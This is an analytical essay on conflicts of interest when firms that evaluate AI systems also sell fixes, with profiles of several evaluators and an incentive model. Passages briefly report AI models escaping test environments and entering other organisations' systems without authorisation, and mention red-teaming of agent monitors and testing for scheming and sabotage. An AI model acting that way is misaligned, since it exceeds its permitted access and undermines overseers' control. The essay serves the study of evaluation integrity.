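# Conflicts of interest when the same firm evaluates AI safety and sells the fixes

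## What the conflict is and why it matters now

A conflict of interest arises in AI safety testing when the firm that looks for faults in an AI system also sells products or advice to correct them. Companies that build AI systems hire outside organisations to attack, measure and inspect those systems, partly to learn what is wrong and partly to have results to show customers and governments. Some of these organisations also sell the same companies filters, monitoring software or advice. Company auditors, credit-rating agencies and product-testing laboratories faced similar conflicts long before AI, and most of the evidence on how to handle them comes from those fields.

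In a hypothetical case, a company builds an AI agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. It hires a testing firm, which finds that instructions hidden in an email can make the agent send money to a stranger. The firm rates the weakness as severe and sells the company a filter that screens incoming emails for hidden instructions. A month later, the firm repeats its test, finds that the attacks fail, and issues a certificate, which the company posts on its website.

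The firm may have acted honestly throughout, and the agent may well be safer than it was. But the firm's interest in selling its filter could have biased its judgment at three points, starting with the first finding. A severity rating depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and a firm with a filter to sell gains by guessing high. It also gains by spending most of its testing time on hidden instructions, which its filter catches, and little on whether the agent miscalculates refunds, a problem it sells no fix for.

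The conflict arises again in the choice of remedy. The company could have capped the refunds the agent can issue alone, retrained the model, or had a clerk approve each payment. One of these might have been cheaper or better than the filter, but the firm earns nothing from any of them.

At the retest, the firm is evaluating its own product. The agent will almost certainly pass if staff rerun the attacks they used when they built the filter, but it may fail if they spend a week inventing new ones, and that failure would embarrass the colleagues who made the sale.

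### The terms

*Evaluation* means testing an AI system, or a developer's safety practices, to find risks and faults. The *evaluator* is the outside company or nonprofit that does the testing, and the *developer* is the company whose system or practices it tests. *Remediation* is work or a product that reduces a risk an evaluation found, such as a filter, retraining or a monitoring tool. *Consulting* is paid advice for the client's own use, such as a recommendation on which filter to buy.

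*Assurance* has a different audience. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA for short, describes an assurance engagement as one in which a firm gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the thing under examination. In the refund case those people are the company's customers. An *attestation* is the formal signed statement that carries the conclusion, here the certificate. (Accountants also speak of an "attestation engagement", a narrower term for work in which someone other than the assurance firm takes responsibility for the information it examines.)

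The conflict is more serious when people other than the buyer rely on the evaluation. A developer that privately buys a test and a filter from the same firm knows about both purchases and can give the firm's advice less weight. A customer who reads the firm's certificate usually doesn't know about either purchase and so can't make the same adjustment.

### Independence and the threats to it

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes an ethics code that many countries have adopted. The code has the most developed vocabulary for describing this problem, but it binds only accountants, and few AI evaluators are accountants. Its rules for assurance work outside financial audits already cover conclusions about a client's legal compliance or internal controls, which are similar to the conclusions an AI evaluator gives when it certifies safeguards.

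Independence in the code has two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means the assessor can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means there are no facts so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the firm had lost its integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

The second part, appearance, is a stricter test than public relations. It depends on the judgment of an imagined outsider who need not be an accountant but must know enough to understand the matter, and who weighs every relevant fact that the assessor knows or could reasonably be expected to know. A testing firm therefore cannot pass by keeping its filter sale quiet, because the outsider is assumed to know about it. Appearance is also the more useful test in practice, because anyone with access to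 the contracts can check who sold what to whom, while nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind.

IESBA sorts the things that endanger independence into five categories, which it calls threats. The AI examples here are invented.

- *Self-interest*: a financial or other interest will wrongly influence the assessor's judgment. An evaluator that earns more from filter licences than from tests rates a borderline weakness as severe.
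- *Self-review*: the assessor will not properly judge earlier work, its own or a colleague's, on which it now relies. An evaluator sets the alarm thresholds for a developer's monitoring system in spring and certifies in autumn that the monitoring works.
- *Advocacy*: the assessor promotes the client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. An evaluator's chief scientist tells legislators, at the developer's request, that a model is fit for release while her own team is still testing it.
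- *Familiarity*: a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic, or too ready to accept the client's work. Testers who have spent two years inside one developer take its safety team's explanation of an odd result without checking it.
- *Intimidation*: real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. A developer hints that an unfavourable report will end the evaluator's access to unreleased models.

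Self-interest and self-review are the most relevant threats here because selling a fix directly creates both. Self-interest can affect the first finding and the choice of remedy, since the firm could win a sale, and both threats can affect the retest. Advocacy, familiarity and intimidation can be just as damaging, but they can also arise at an evaluator that sells only tests.

IESBA's code comes close to describing the refund case, except that it refers to IT controls rather than a filter. Its rules on extra services for assurance clients cover selling or licensing technology to the client as well as giving advice. One of its examples of a self-review threat is a firm that designs, implements, operates or monitors IT controls and then gives assurance on a report about those controls.

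The definition of self-review covers work by anyone in the same firm, so having a second team do the retest does not remove the threat. IESBA does list using separate staff among the measures that might reduce the threat to an acceptable level. If no measure can do that, the firm must change or drop the extra service, or end the assurance work.

None of this assumes that anyone is dishonest. IESBA warns that bias may be unconscious, and it lists confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs, as one form. The engineer who built the filter believes it works, and that belief may compromise a retest as much as a sales bonus would.

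### Combined services and client-pays

People often confuse this conflict with a more general one, in which the party being judged chooses and pays its own judge. This is called the client-pays model, or issuer-pays in credit ratings. Two changes to the refund case show that the problems are distinct.

Even if the testing firm gave up its filter business and sold only tests, it would have a reason to go easy on the agent, because the company would still pick the firm, pay it, and decide whether to hire it again next year. IESBA recognises this pressure too, and gives an individual's worry about losing a longstanding client as an example of a self-interest threat.

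Now suppose the firm still sells filters, but a government agency selects the firm and pays for the tests. The company being tested can no longer reward a lenient report with another testing contract. But the firm still profits if its report frightens the company into buying a filter, and it still evaluates its own filter at the retest.

The two conflicts therefore need different remedies. Changing who appoints and pays the evaluator addresses the client-pays problem, but the evaluator still has a product to sell. Restricting what the evaluator may sell, as company audit laws do, addresses the combined-services problem, but the developer can still shop around for a lenient evaluator. The two conflicts can also bias findings in opposite directions. An evaluator that depends on the client's goodwill mostly has reason to be lenient, whereas one with a filter to sell can benefit from an alarming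 first report and a forgiving retest. How to discount an evaluator's findings therefore depends on which conflict it has.

IESBA's code covers fees and extra services in separate sections, but the fee for an extra service is one of the factors a firm must weigh when it judges how serious the threat is. Commentators on AI tend to distinguish the two less carefully. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope from a developer and issues a favourable report, then supposes that the same firm also helped to design the controls. The narrow scope is a client-pays problem and the design work is a combined-services problem, and each would exist without the other.

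### The White House accord

Desai was writing about an agreement that has made these distinctions urgent, on a timescale of weeks. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Elon Musk for xAI; and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). The signing followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

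The accord is short, one page of text and one of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its operative clauses, under which each company accepts "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
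2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone remedies any problems.
3. An outside check on whether the controls, monitoring and detection do their job, for which the company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

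The internal team and the board committee are thus responsible for repair. The text leaves open who may supply the repair, and the outside evaluator is an obvious candidate because it knows the fault better than anyone else.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories said, though, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as industry self-regulation and wrote that Amodei told reporters while signing that it was only "a start".

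The September text had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines with them, which the White House published that evening. The December list of companies names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports no stated penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

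The description of the outsider's job also changed between the two documents. In September, the job was to assess whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from Reuters, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This may just be loose drafting in a press statement. But if the wording is meant literally, the auditor would be operating one of the controls, and would be reviewing its own work if it later reported on whether those controls were effective.

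Desai's main complaint is that the accord asks for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to make them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognises an assessor as competent and impartial. The article discloses that she is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the rules she proposes would favour firms like hers.

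A second auditor made a similar case three days later. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. Sullivan openly states his commercial interest in the second point. Both critics could gain from stricter entry rules, so the particular rules they suggest deserve close scrutiny. Their interest is a weak reason to doubt the gap itself, since anyone can check that the clause on outside assessment uses the word "independent" twice without defining it.

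The gap is also old. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned that conflicts of interest can compromise outside audits of algorithmic systems, as they had in audits of companies' environmental and social records. In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Some of those commitments involved third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) observed that they lacked any detail on who would do the auditing.

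The September signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Faisal reports that their communication with the task force will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If this process produces a common definition of independence, the companies under audit will have had a large part in writing it. Until then, each of the six will define independence for itself in the contract it signs with its auditor before the end of December.

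## Listing what the evaluator sells and who pays for it

A developer cannot write a useful independence clause until it knows what its evaluator stands to gain or lose from the findings. Much of this information is public, on product pages and in funding announcements and conflict-of-interest policies. The evaluator can supply the rest in writing. The aim is a list with one line for each interest, covering five areas:

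1. Everything the evaluator and its affiliates sell, to any customer. In the refund case, the email filter belongs on the list even if the company never buys it, because a published report on hidden instructions advertises the filter to other companies.
2. Everything the developer gives the evaluator, in cash or in kind. Free model access, computing credits and desk space count, because the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for them and the developer can take them away.
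3. The evaluator's owners, investors and donors, and what else they own. An evaluator may have no stake in the developer while its largest investor has a stake in the developer's main rival.
4. Personal ties, such as evaluation staff who used to work for the developer, who are discussing a job there, or whose relatives work there.
5. Deals under discussion, such as an acquisition, an investment or a larger contract. These are the hardest to discover, because the parties usually keep them confidential, and they can be worth far more than the evaluation.

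A source of income belongs on the list if a finding could raise or lower its value, and the size of that change should be compared with the evaluation fee. In the refund case, a severe rating raises the value of the filter business and may lower the value of next year's testing contract. If the firm also sells payroll training to hospitals, that income can come off the list because no finding about the agent is likely to affect it.

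Interests change while the work is under way, so the evaluator should update the list before it publishes as well as before it signs.

OpenAI's first outside assessors differ in what they sell and who pays them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations for a pilot of embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access to internal models and records. Apollo Research and Goodfire offer remediation products as well as evaluation. METR sells no remediation. Transluce offers a diagnostic tool that can help with repairs, but it took no money from any developer in 2025.

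### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists, for example, a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

Apollo operated under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its evaluations, and that it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market. It set up a separate product team and raised a seed round, led by the investment firm 50Y, to fund the product work. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and some of its research.

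Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitoring tool for AI agents that write code. The company introduced it in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) as an oversight layer that detects more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code. By the company's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Watcher also had a live mode that could block an agent's action or steer the agent back on track.

Watcher overlaps closely with what Apollo evaluates. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their own monitors for coding agents. Anthropic's, called auto mode, decides whether to allow or block an agent's next action, as Watcher's live mode does. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes pilots in which Apollo attacked both companies' monitors to find their weaknesses. Apollo published its lessons from auto mode in July 2026 and tested OpenAI's Codex auto-review in September. It is now working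 with OpenAI to mitigate the vulnerabilities it found.

If Apollo finds that a developer's built-in monitor misses dangerous actions, that developer's customers have a reason to buy Watcher, so a harsh finding could raise the product's value. The repair work also creates a self-review threat if Apollo later retests Codex auto-review. Apollo does publish monitoring research to help developers improve their own monitors, which works against its interest in selling Watcher. None of this is evidence that Apollo has slanted a result, but a reader of its monitoring reports would want to know whether the developer being evaluated buys Watcher or is considering it.

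Apollo's published safeguards mostly deal with other conflicts. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) summarises its internal policy. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, and it follows four rules:

- It refuses work in which its pay depends on the outcome.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
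- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation off the evaluation of that organisation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The first rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report. It does not cover a Watcher sale that follows from an alarming report, because the sale would be a separate transaction. The rule on financial interests covers only stakes in the developer, so a researcher who stood to gain from Watcher's success could still take part. The four rules do not mention product sales. Apollo published the summary in November 2025, two months before it announced the product team.

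The January announcement added safeguards at board level. Apollo reserved the third board seat, and the sixth once the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. On a three-seat board, he can object, but the other two directors can outvote him. Apollo also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from its nonprofit predecessor, then paid the assessed price. This protects the charity's money but has little bearing on the reliability of later evaluations.

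The separation of the product team is also only partial. According to the May update, the monitoring team has a research subteam and a product subteam that "feed into each other", while the scheming researchers work in a different team. The division between monitoring and scheming research matters for the OpenAI pilot. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research sent six people into OpenAI for four months to examine four areas. Three concern whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. The fourth, whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable, is the closest to Apollo's monitoring business.

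### Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. Its business is designed to combine diagnosis and repair, and it describes its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. Its main product is Ember, an interpretability platform. It is also working on retraining models, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in Ben's Bites' *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. If a Goodfire assessment traced a fault to a model's internal workings, the finding might also give the developer a reason to buy Goodfire's tools.

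Goodfire's ownership is a further complication, because the company is assessing OpenAI with money from one of OpenAI's main competitors. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, and Dataconomy (2025) listed Anthropic among the other investors. A later round of $150 million valued the company at $1.25 billion.

OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations during the summer between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly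 interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in its last reported funding round.

These interests could bias a report in different ways. A harsh report on OpenAI might benefit Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, but it might equally offend OpenAI, a possible buyer. A report that found something OpenAI's own staff had missed could raise the price OpenAI would pay for Goodfire. It is hard to say which effect would be strongest, but a possible $5 billion sale would be worth far more than any plausible fee for an assessment. Employees who own Goodfire shares would also gain personally from a sale. Readers of Goodfire's findings therefore need to know whether the talks have ended, and if so when.

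A common definition of independence would miss most of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Goodfire could meet that standard even if a developer owned part of Goodfire. A contract needs to cover both the evaluator's shares in developers and developers' shares in the evaluator, including rivals of the developer being assessed.

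Goodfire is one such target, and Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software, is another. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks between Trail of Bits and OpenAI. An acquisition would make an outside security firm part of a developer, and the possibility can affect the firm's incentives long before anyone signs a deal.

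### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, lists one product on its website, Docent, which helps users analyse how AI agents behave. Docent is more a diagnostic tool than a filter, but diagnosis and repair can be hard to separate. Transluce wrote in a fundraising appeal that developers had used its systems to align frontier models such as Claude 4.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows it to accept money from developers for evaluations or products, but requires it to publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees each year. In 2025, unrestricted donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The developers themselves paid nothing, so none of them can have paid for Docent that year. As of the November update, Transluce had done no paid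 evaluations.

These figures matter for Transluce's work at OpenAI because the larger share came from employees of Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic employees who own stock in the company could gain if OpenAI looked unsafe, though people who donate to an AI safety nonprofit may have other motives. When Transluce publishes findings about a particular system, its policy requires it to disclose any relevant funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

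The 38% total also depends on defining a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift. A donation from a person who left the week before would not count, so anyone comparing evaluators should also ask about gifts from recent former employees.

The policy also sets firmer limits. Transluce refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control or put areas of research off limits, and as an organisation it holds no equity in developers. It excludes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. The policy follows AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the forum and still chairs it. Compliance with AEF-1 therefore shows what Transluce has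 promised, but Transluce helped set those conditions.

For the OpenAI pilot, Transluce and its staff accept no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says the team may use some of its own tools on the models. If that includes Docent, OpenAI will see firsthand how useful it is, and the list should record any later sale.

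### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has the strictest funding rules of the four. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by their employees. Such donations supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. Most of METR's income comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

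AI companies give METR "significant free tokens" (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that several developers also provided ongoing free access for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this support. The list should include the support, with an estimate of what METR would pay for the same usage.

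METR can face a self-review threat without selling anything. It prototyped a method for matching developers' planned safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. When METR assesses how well such a policy works, it is partly judging an approach it helped to invent. The threat is much weaker than when a firm retests its own filter, because each developer wrote its own policy and METR earns nothing from it.

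Personal ties have drawn more criticism than financial ones. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, had also just hired an employee from Anthropic. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, which leaves open when discussions about the seat began. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

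*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR report disclosing that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares an office with some developers' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to stop evaluating Anthropic altogether. The comparison is harsh on METR, which has published more about its conflicts than most evaluators, but it shows how far the field is from the standard that financial auditors must meet.

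| | Evaluation | Remediation products | Who pays | Owners | Stated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming, attacks on developers' monitors, OpenAI pilot | Watcher, a monitor for coding agents | Developers at market rates, investors, some philanthropy | Private investors, with 50Y leading the seed round | No pay tied to outcomes, no outside grants or investments from evaluated organisations, recusal, mission directors |
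| Goodfire | OpenAI pilot | Ember platform, work on retraining models | Venture investors | Investors including Menlo Ventures and Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot protocol on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, which applies to all four |
| Transluce | Behaviour research, incident investigations, OpenAI pilot | Docent, mainly a diagnostic tool | Donors, including developers' employees; OpenAI covers computing for the pilot | None (nonprofit) | Yearly revenue disclosure, no funder control, no equity in developers, recusal |
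| METR | Risk assessments, incident investigations, OpenAI pilot | None | Donors, a European AI Office contract, free tokens from developers | None (nonprofit) | No funding from AI companies, no donations from their employees, published conflict policy |

### Insurers and consulting firms

Some organisations influence evaluations without being evaluators in the usual sense. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a specialised insurer that also writes standards for AI systems. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AIUC donated to AVERI, a new nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said AIUC saw the value of audits for checking compliance with its standards.

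An insurer's interest differs from a filter seller's. If it covers losses caused by an AI agent, a lenient assessment costs it money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. But it also profits when more businesses decide they need insurance and certification. An insurer that offered a certificate and a policy together would lose a premium each time it refused the certificate. When an evaluator tests against a standard, the list should therefore include what the standard's author sells.

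AVERI works on auditing standards and does no audits, so it has no testing fees or remedy to protect. Its donors should still be listed, because they include AIUC and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

Large consulting firms sell too many services for a full list to be useful. Anthropic names Accenture as one of its evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio, and Curi mentions that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. For such firms, it is more useful to list only the business that a finding could plausibly affect, such as consulting for the developer, AI security services, and contracts to install the developer's models for other clients. Installation contracts are easy to overlook, but a consultancy that earns fees from installing a model has reason to hope that the model looks safe, even if the developer pays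 it nothing.

### Shared funders and staff moves

A list of direct payments can miss influence that passes through intermediaries. This is the main complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a blog post of 28 November about the AI Evaluator Forum and its twelve member organisations. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, mapped the links between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and described a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create evaluation organisations, and staff move freely among all three.

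His examples of staff moves include Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser at Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists pooled funds from Longview among its funding sources.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money stood between them and the evaluators. He doubts that a nonprofit in the middle is enough to cut the influence. He also applies METR's own conflict test to METR. METR tells staff to imagine publishing a potential conflict in full and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suspects that many outsiders would. METR's test is close to IESBA's test of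 independence in appearance.

His map shows connections, but he does not identify any finding that they changed. He says his point is about the structure, whatever the individuals intend. That is a fair reason to question appearances, but it groups very different ties together. A grant from a foundation whose founder once invested in Anthropic is a much weaker incentive than a possible takeover by the company being evaluated. It is also unclear which way the bias would run. Donors with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring reports, while donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Because the criticism concerns funders and careers, it applies even to METR, which refuses developers' money.

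People involved with the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He was not persuaded, and argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), posted on 3 December, that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who, during an evaluation, gets a job offer from the developer at four times his salary, plus equity. METR had already responded to similar criticism in September, telling Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers. That reply addresses direct payments but not Bak-Coleman's question about what the donors own.

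Whether or not AEF-1 changes, a developer or a reader can turn his objections into direct questions for an evaluator. Which of your assessors worked or consulted for this developer in the past two years? Are any of them discussing a job there? Do your five largest donors own shares in an AI company? If the evaluator doesn't know the answer to the last question, it can ask the donors.

Bak-Coleman also raises an interest that disclosure cannot remove, the evaluator's need for future access. METR sells nothing to developers and takes none of their money, but it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

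## Working out which way the incentive pushes

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to be lenient even if it sells no fixes. Selling fixes adds a second pressure, and the two together can lead the same firm to exaggerate some faults and play down others. A rough calculation before testing starts can predict which faults the firm has reason to exaggerate and which to play down.

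### A model of one doubtful finding

The calculation applies to doubtful faults, meaning results that a competent tester could defend either reporting as serious or dismissing as minor. Clear-cut faults leave less room for bias. The firm's gain from reporting a doubtful fault, compared with leaving it out, is:

gain from reporting = qR − dF

R is the profit the firm would make on the fix, and q is how much reporting the fault raises the chance of selling that fix. F is the value of future evaluation work for the same client, and d is how much reporting the fault raises the chance of losing that work. The firm has a financial reason to report the fault if qR − dF is positive, and to keep quiet if it is negative.

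In the refund agent example, with invented figures, the email filter would earn the testing firm $600,000 in profit, and future testing for the company is worth $400,000. The testers find that hidden instructions sometimes work, but only under conditions that may never arise in practice. They also find signs that the agent miscalculates refunds. Confirming the miscalculation would block the launch, and the firm sells no fix for it. A worried client might still buy the filter as a general precaution, so q is small but not zero.

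| | Hidden instructions | Miscalculated refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of selling the filter (q) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected profit from the filter (qR) | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Added chance of losing future testing (d) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss of future testing (dF) | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| Gain from reporting | $120,000 | −$260,000 |

The firm therefore has a reason to over-report the fault it can fix and to under-report the one it can't. An alarming section on hidden instructions makes the firm look strict, and a reader might then mistake its silence about refunds for good news.

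The formula also shows the effect of removing only one of the two conflicts. If the firm gives up its filter business, R is zero, and reporting the hidden instructions costs it $120,000 because the client can still take its testing elsewhere. A ban on selling fixes would thus remove the firm's reason to exaggerate but leave it with a reason to keep quiet. If a public agency appointed and paid the firm instead, d would be zero, and the firm would gain $240,000 and $60,000 from reporting the two faults. The gain reaches zero only with both changes.

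The list of the evaluator's interests can supply real values for R and F. R should be profit rather than price, which makes software more of a concern than consulting, since another licence costs the seller almost nothing. If the evaluator publishes its findings, R should include possible sales to other readers. F should include free model access and anything else the developer could withdraw. The probabilities are harder to estimate, but an evaluator with enough past clients can count how many bought a product and how many returned for more testing, after severe reports and after mild ones. The ratios help even without good estimates, because reporting pays whenever q divided by d is greater than F divided by R, which is two-thirds in this example.

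The formula gives the direction of the incentive and its size in dollars, but not the size of the resulting bias, because many people resist the incentive and others lean towards their employer's interest without noticing. It also treats the firm as one person. A tester on a fixed salary may not care about filter sales, while a manager with a sales target may care a great deal.

### Reputation, liability and the retest

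Fear of exposure pushes against both kinds of bias. If the firm keeps quiet about the refund fault, it saves $260,000, but the fault may later cause losses that an investigator traces to the missing finding. If the chance of that is 5%, honesty pays better only if the firm expects exposure to cost it more than $5.2 million in damages and lost business. For the exaggerated finding, if the chance of somebody proving the exaggeration is 10%, the cost would have to exceed $1.2 million.

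Those sums are large compared with a $400,000 testing relationship, and the probabilities may be generous. A doubtful fault is one on which a competent tester could defend either judgment, so bias is hard to prove. Concern for reputation is better at preventing gross errors, such as missing an attack any competent tester would have tried.

The firm's incentives change at the retest because it has already sold the filter. Suppose the filter stops the original attacks but misses several new ones. If the firm reports this, it faces, say, a 50% chance of having to refund $600,000 and a 20% chance of losing $400,000 in future testing work. Its expected loss is $380,000. Other customers may also hear that the filter failed. The firm might recover some of the loss by selling an upgrade, but it would first have to admit that its product did not work.

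In the first round of testing, the two pressures partly cancel out, since the firm has a reason to raise alarm so it can sell a fix, but also a reason to be lenient so it can keep the client. At the retest, both pressures favor leniency, because the firm wants the filter to pass and so does a client that wants to launch.

A money-back guarantee can make this worse if the seller also decides whether the product has failed. Guarantees usually discipline sellers, but in this case a larger refund gives the seller a stronger reason to find that the product works.

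### Services that buyers cannot judge

A developer could correct for much of this if it could tell afterwards whether it had needed the fix, but often it can't. If it installs the filter and no attack succeeds for a year, the filter may have stopped attackers, or nobody may have attacked.

Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what is needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brings together the theory, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. In its basic model, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one and doesn't know which. The expensive treatment cures both, and the cheap one cures only the minor problem, so the customer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. A driver who needed oil but got a new engine has a working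 car and can't tell that the engine was unnecessary. Drivers discover that they got the wrong treatment only when they needed an engine and got oil, because the car still doesn't work.

Sellers can exploit this ignorance in three ways, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

- *Overtreatment* is selling more than the customer needs, such as a filter when a cap on refunds would have been enough.
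- *Undertreatment* is selling too little, such as a filter when the model needs retraining.
- *Overcharging* is billing for work the seller did not do, such as three weeks of expert attacks when the firm ran an automated script overnight.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is more optimistic than the examples suggest. Prices alone can keep sellers honest if customers are alike, are in effect committed to whoever makes the diagnosis, and can verify which treatment they received. Sellers then do best by setting prices that earn them the same profit on every treatment. A mechanic who makes the same profit on an engine as on an oil change has no reason to lie about which one the car needs. If customers can't verify the treatment but can hold the seller liable when it is inadequate, a single price for any repair has the same effect.

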